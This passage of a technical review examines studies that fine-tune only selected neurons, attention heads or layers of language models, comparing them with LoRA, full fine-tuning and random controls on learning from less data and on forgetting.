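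A better rule, which the paper calls branching, tests each token in turn. The researchers give the model the first few tokens of the sampled solution, let it finish by always choosing the most likely next token, and check the answer. They then add one more token and repeat. The pivotal token is the first one that changes the final answer from right to wrong, or from wrong to right. In the pair above, the model had correctly worked out that a year group had 29 boys, noted that 6 girls were absent, and written "but". The final answer was right when the next token was "the" and wrong when it was "no".

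Each training example consists of the text before a pivotal token, a desired next token and an undesired one. Branching takes a lot of compute, since finding a pivotal token at position 60 requires about 60 completed solutions.

#### Learning which components to train

The next step is to find components that push the model towards the desired token. CCA gives every MLP neuron, and the query, key and value parts of every attention head, a number m between 0 and 1, and scales the component's output by

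scaling coefficient = 1 + m

A component with an m of 0 stays as it is, and one with an m of 1 has its output doubled. Training adjusts these numbers, together called a mask, to minimise

loss = −(score of desired token − score of undesired token) + λ Σ m

The last term penalizes every component the mask includes. Suppose λ is 0.005. If doubling a neuron widens the gap between the two scores by 0.02, including it lowers the loss by 0.015, so its m rises towards 1. If doubling it widens the gap by only 0.003, including it raises the loss by 0.002, so its m falls to 0. Unlike attribution, this method tests the components together, so it can account for how they interact.

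The researchers use the doubling only to choose components. In the final step, they remove the mask and train the chosen components' weights for up to 50 updates, freezing everything else. Each update uses all the training pairs at once and widens the gap between the desired and undesired tokens. They test the model on separate problems during training and keep the best version.

#### Results

They used GSM-Symbolic, a test with 100 templates based on school word problems and 50 versions of each. For each template, they used 26 versions for training, 4 for choosing settings and 20 for the final test, or 2,600, 400 and 2,000 problems in total. They trained only on templates where the model scored below 80%, and only on problems for which they could find both a right and a wrong solution.

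The table shows accuracy on the test problems, using the branching rule. "No mask" means training on the same pairs without restricting which components could change.

| Model | Original | CCA | No mask | LoRA | Pairs for CCA | Problems for LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.7% | 88.1% | 87.5% | 85.0% | 512 | 676 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 41.1% | 52.5% | 53.2% | 57.9% | 1,244 | 2,028 |
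| OLMo 2 13B | 74.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% | 79.7% | 845 | 1,118 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.9% | 79.4% | 80.6% | 74.6% | 983 | 1,222 |

CCA's largest gain was 11.4 points, in Gemma 2 2B, where the mask selected 1.59% of components. LoRA gained 16.8 points on the same model. Across the four models, the average gain was 7.2 points with CCA, 7.5 without the mask and 6.8 with LoRA.

The "no mask" column isolates the effect of choosing which components to train. That choice made a difference of between −1.2 and +0.6 points, about as much as results varied between runs. Finding the right token mattered far more. With the mask in place, using the first differing token instead of the pivotal one cut the gain from 11.4 to 2.9 points in Gemma 2 2B and from 7.4 to 4.1 in Gemma 2 9B. CCA therefore improved the models mainly by training them at the point where their own solutions went wrong.

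CCA's advantage in data is also uncertain. It trained on 61–80% as many examples as LoRA, but it drew its pairs from the same pool of problems and discarded problems without a usable pair. Choosing settings took another 400 problems, which for Gemma 2 9B is nearly as many as CCA trained on. LoRA never trained on the pairs, because Prakash and colleagues regarded them as part of their own method, so the comparison mixes a difference in data with a difference in method. LoRA's results were also erratic. It left OLMo 2 7B worse than before at five of the eight learning rates they tried, which suggests that the training examples suited the model poorly rather than that there were too few of them. However, CCA needs only a way to check final answers, because the model writes the solutions itself, and this could save money where worked solutions are expensive.

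In Gemma 2 2B, CCA also trained roughly 8% of the model's weights, around ten times as many as LoRA. The 1.59% is a share of components, which differ greatly in size. The mask selected on average 180 of the 208 query heads, which have about 590,000 weights each, and about 4,000 MLP neurons, which have about 7,000 each. The 8% also includes the key and value heads.

The side effects were small. On MMLU, the trivia test TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, CCA with branching changed scores by −0.6 to +2.0 points, and LoRA changed them by −2.0 to +1.9. Training without the mask was about as harmless as training with it, except when Prakash and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B on first differing tokens. In that case, its TriviaQA score fell by 4.0 points without the mask and by 0.4 with it. The gains from training may not carry over to new kinds of problem, because the test problems came from the same templates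 as the training problems.

CCA assumes that fine-tuning mostly strengthens circuits a model already has. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) partly contradicts this assumption. In three models fine-tuned on maths tasks, new circuits appeared during training, and the connections between components changed more than the components themselves. If learning often creates new connections, training only the parts that already help may leave out others that would have become useful.

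### Keystone neurons

*Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, presented at ICML in 2026, takes nearly the opposite approach, training the neurons that a model uses for everything rather than those for one skill. The paper defines a neuron as a row or column of any weight matrix, including those in attention. By that definition, the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B has 1,245,184 neurons, compared with about 459,000 hidden units in its MLPs.

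The search uses four prompts: a general-knowledge question, a maths problem, a programming task and a word problem in Chinese. The model answers each one, and the researchers average each neuron's absolute activation over the answer. For each prompt, they list the most active neurons in each matrix, then keep only those that appear on all four lists. Finally, they zero more and more of these neurons, starting with the most active, until the model fails.

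In Llama 3.1 8B, it took only 90 neurons, or 0.0072% of the total. The neurons found with five separate sets of prompts overlapped by 97% on average. In the other models, this overlap ranged from 74% to 95%.

#### Zeroing and scaling them

Zeroing the 90 neurons reduced Llama's accuracy to zero on tests of general knowledge, maths, programming and multilingual problems, while zeroing 90 random neurons barely changed it. The collapse is unsurprising, since the researchers enlarged the set until they got one. But it took strikingly few neurons, as they had to zero about 144,000 random ones to get the same result.

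A score of zero on MMLU is worse than the 25% expected from guessing, so the model must have stopped giving answers that the test could recognise. The score therefore doesn't show that all the model's knowledge is in those neurons. In Qwen3-8B, all four scores also fell to zero, but perplexity on web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5, so that model could still predict text fairly well even though it could no longer answer a question.

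In two Qwen2.5 models, scaling keystone neurons by coefficients very close to 1 made little difference, but moderate amplification or suppression quickly lowered the average score. Random neurons could be scaled over a much wider range without the same harm. Holding Llama's keystone neurons at their average activations was as bad as zeroing them, so the model depends on how their activations vary from token to token. Keystone neurons are therefore a poor target for amplification, and a search based only on high activation during a task could easily select them by mistake.

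#### Training them

The researchers then trained only these neurons on 10,000 maths solutions and compared the result with full fine-tuning on the same data. In a separate experiment, they trained models on 10,000 examples to classify prompts as safe or unsafe.

| Model and test | Original | Full fine-tuning | Keystone neurons only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 31.4% | 51.2% |
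| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 83.4% | 70.1% | 84.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 70.9% | 62.5% | 69.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, safety classification | 71.5% | 75.7% | 82.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MATH-500 | 23.6% | 25.0% | 29.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, GSM8K | 29.3% | 45.0% | 50.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | 41.1% | 41.4% | 44.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, safety classification | 52.0% | 69.2% | 73.4% |

The gains in the 1B model and in safety classification are substantial, especially as 90 neurons have only about 370,000 weights in total. On maths in the larger model, training only keystone neurons beat full fine-tuning mostly because full fine-tuning made the model worse. With only keystone neurons trained, the model solved 8 more of the 500 MATH-500 problems than the original, while after full fine-tuning it solved 91 fewer.

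Both methods used the same learning rate, which may have been unfair to full fine-tuning, because training every weight usually calls for a lower rate than training a few. Full fine-tuning at a lower rate might have avoided the damage. The researchers report no results for LoRA, for training random neurons or for other amounts of data, so we can't tell whether keystone neurons are especially good ones to train or whether training almost any small set would have protected the model. MathNeuro and RSN-Tune avoid neurons that the model uses for everything, yet here training only such neurons did little harm to other abilities.

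The paper's explanation is that training made tiny adjustments to important channels. It reports an average change of 0.00000005 in keystone weights, about 5,000 times smaller than under full fine-tuning. This is puzzling because the optimiser, AdamW, normally moves a weight by about the learning rate at each step, here up to 0.00002. The average may include frozen weights in the same matrices, in which case the few trained weights would have changed by ordinary amounts. If they had moved as far as they did under full fine-tuning, averaging over a whole model in which only 0.0072% of neurons changed would give about 0.00000002, close to the reported figure.

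### Training neurons for a programming language

Programming languages make a good test of selection, because researchers can check code by running it. Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, scored each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B on code in five languages:

score = average of |activation| × |gradient of the loss|

Neurons here include units in the attention blocks as well as the MLPs. A neuron belongs to a language if its score for that language is at least 1.5 times its score for any other language and is among the top 1% overall. The score uses absolute values, so it measures how much a neuron matters but not whether it helps or hinders.

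The selection was very precise for some languages. Zeroing the 315 neurons selected for Go cut the number of Go problems the model solved from 57 to 7 out of 164, while Python fell only from 76 to 73. Zeroing 315 random neurons left 54 Go problems solved. The selection was less precise for Python, where zeroing the selected neurons reduced JavaScript performance almost as much as Python performance. LAPE's selections were much worse than either of these. Zeroing the neurons it selected for Java slightly improved the model's Java performance.

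Yin and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on one language at a time and compared their method with LoRA. They describe unfreezing whole modules, such as a gate matrix, but one gate matrix in this model holds about 0.7% of its weights, and they trained between 0.03% and 0.48%. They must therefore have trained only part of each matrix. LoRA trained 0.53%. The scores are the share of programming problems for which at least one of three attempts worked:

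| Language trained | Original | LoRA | Selected neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 36% | 42% | 46% |
| C++ | 48% | 48% | 50% |
| JavaScript | 38% | 52% | 44% |

All the scores are multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 problems per language. If so, training selected neurons led by only two problems in Python, and LoRA led by four in JavaScript. The methods differed more clearly in how much the model forgot. Scores in languages the model was not being trained on fell by an average of 2.6% of their starting values with selected neurons and 7.0% with LoRA. Training fewer weights might be enough to explain the smaller drop, and Yin and colleagues did not test this by training randomly chosen neurons.

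They came closer to testing data efficiency with Ruby, for which they had little data. The model had to describe code in English, and they selected layers rather than neurons. They put LoRA components only in the middle and later layers, where code with the same meaning in different languages produces similar internal states. Trained on Ruby alone, this version scored 13.1 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human descriptions, while a version with LoRA in a broader set of layers scored 14.8. Training first on Python and Java raised the restricted version's score to 16.2 but did not help the broader one, which scored 14.7. Restricting training to selected layers therefore helped only when the model had also trained on plentiful data from other languages.

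### Why language neurons failed in one study and worked in another

Human languages provide the best evidence on random controls. Most languages have few labelled examples, so researchers often train a model on a task in English and hope that the skill carries over. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, asked whether language neurons could help. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 100,000 English examples of XNLI, where the model has to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They then tested it in other languages:

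| Neurons trained | Vietnamese | Hindi | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Those LAPE linked to the test language | 80.1% | 74.9% | 69.8% |
| Random | 80.1% | 74.8% | 69.8% |

Training the language neurons didn't help, and the results were almost identical to those from training random neurons. Fixing the neurons' activations during the test didn't reliably improve results either, and sometimes made them much worse. On a Chinese question-answering test, setting the neurons to their average activations for Chinese text lowered the share of exactly correct answers from 56% to 10%. Mondal and colleagues suspect that these neurons also serve other functions that the task needs.

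However, the experiment gave the neurons little chance to make a difference. The researchers trained the attention blocks in every case, and these may have learned most of the task by themselves. The training text was also in English, so neurons that respond mainly to Urdu would have been inactive for most of it and had little to learn from. The result is good evidence against using language neurons as a shortcut for transferring skills from English, but weak evidence about whether they can learn from text in the language they respond to.

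Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models*, tested that directly. They used LAPE to find neurons for 12 languages, including Welsh, Maltese and Nepali, then trained each language's neurons on text in that language while freezing the rest of the model, including attention. In Llama 3.1 8B, they trained between 1,150 neurons for Georgian and 6,020 for Welsh, or 0.2–0.9% of the model's weights.

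On average, training the selected neurons gave better results on translation, reading comprehension and topic classification than full fine-tuning, LoRA or training the same number of random neurons, so the choice of neurons did matter here. General ability hardly changed, going from 63.1 before training to 63.0 after. Gurgurov and colleagues used a learning rate ten times lower for full fine-tuning than for the other methods, which makes the comparison with full fine-tuning fairer than in the keystone study.

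Training only selected neurons still used a lot of data, up to 100 million tokens of text per language. For some languages, the researchers varied the amount from 50 to 200 million tokens, but even 50 million is far more than is available in many small languages.

### Learning from 25 to 100 examples

*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether training only selected neurons lets a model learn from less data, but it studies attention heads instead of neurons. It starts with models that could judge whether an Indonesian text was positive, negative or neutral, and adapts them to four related languages: Acehnese, Buginese, Javanese and Minangkabau. Each run used 25, 50, 75 or 100 training examples and was repeated with four random seeds.

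They first found the heads that supported correct answers in Indonesian, which were about 63 of the 512 heads in Llama 3.2 1B. Ablating them lowered accuracy in Indonesian by 53%, compared with 14% for the same number of random heads from the rest of the model. They then trained only the selected heads and the model's small rescaling layers. For comparison, they trained the whole model and, separately, equally small sets of heads that were random, irrelevant to the task, or working against the right answer.

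The model learned the new languages well when only the selected heads were trained, but it sometimes learned them just as well with full fine-tuning or with the other sets of heads. Nur'aini and colleagues suggest that training can either adjust the parts of a model that already do a job or get other parts to do it. If so, a large effect under ablation shows which parts the model uses now, but not which could learn fastest. This fits Wang and Veitch's results from optimising edits to random heads. Training only the selected heads had a more consistent advantage in preserving the model's ability in Indonesian and on related tasks.

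Together, the studies provide much better evidence of less forgetting than of learning from fewer examples:

| Study | Training data | Evidence that fewer examples are enough | Selected parts compared with random ones in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prakash and colleagues | 512–1,244 pairs | Weak: one amount per model, and LoRA had different data | Not tested, but training without a mask did as well |
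| *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* | 10,000 examples | None: one amount | Not tested |
| Yin and colleagues | One dataset per language | None for neurons | Not tested |
| Mondal and colleagues | 100,000 examples | None: no gain | No better |
| Gurgurov and colleagues | Up to 200 million tokens | None at small sizes | Better |
| Nur'aini and colleagues | 25–100 examples | Mixed: other heads sometimes did as well | Less forgetting, but not always more accurate |

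Less forgetting may be reason enough to train only selected parts of a model when only 100 examples are available, since training on a small dataset can easily damage the model's existing abilities. But less forgetting does not imply that training on 100 examples will work as well as training on 1,000.
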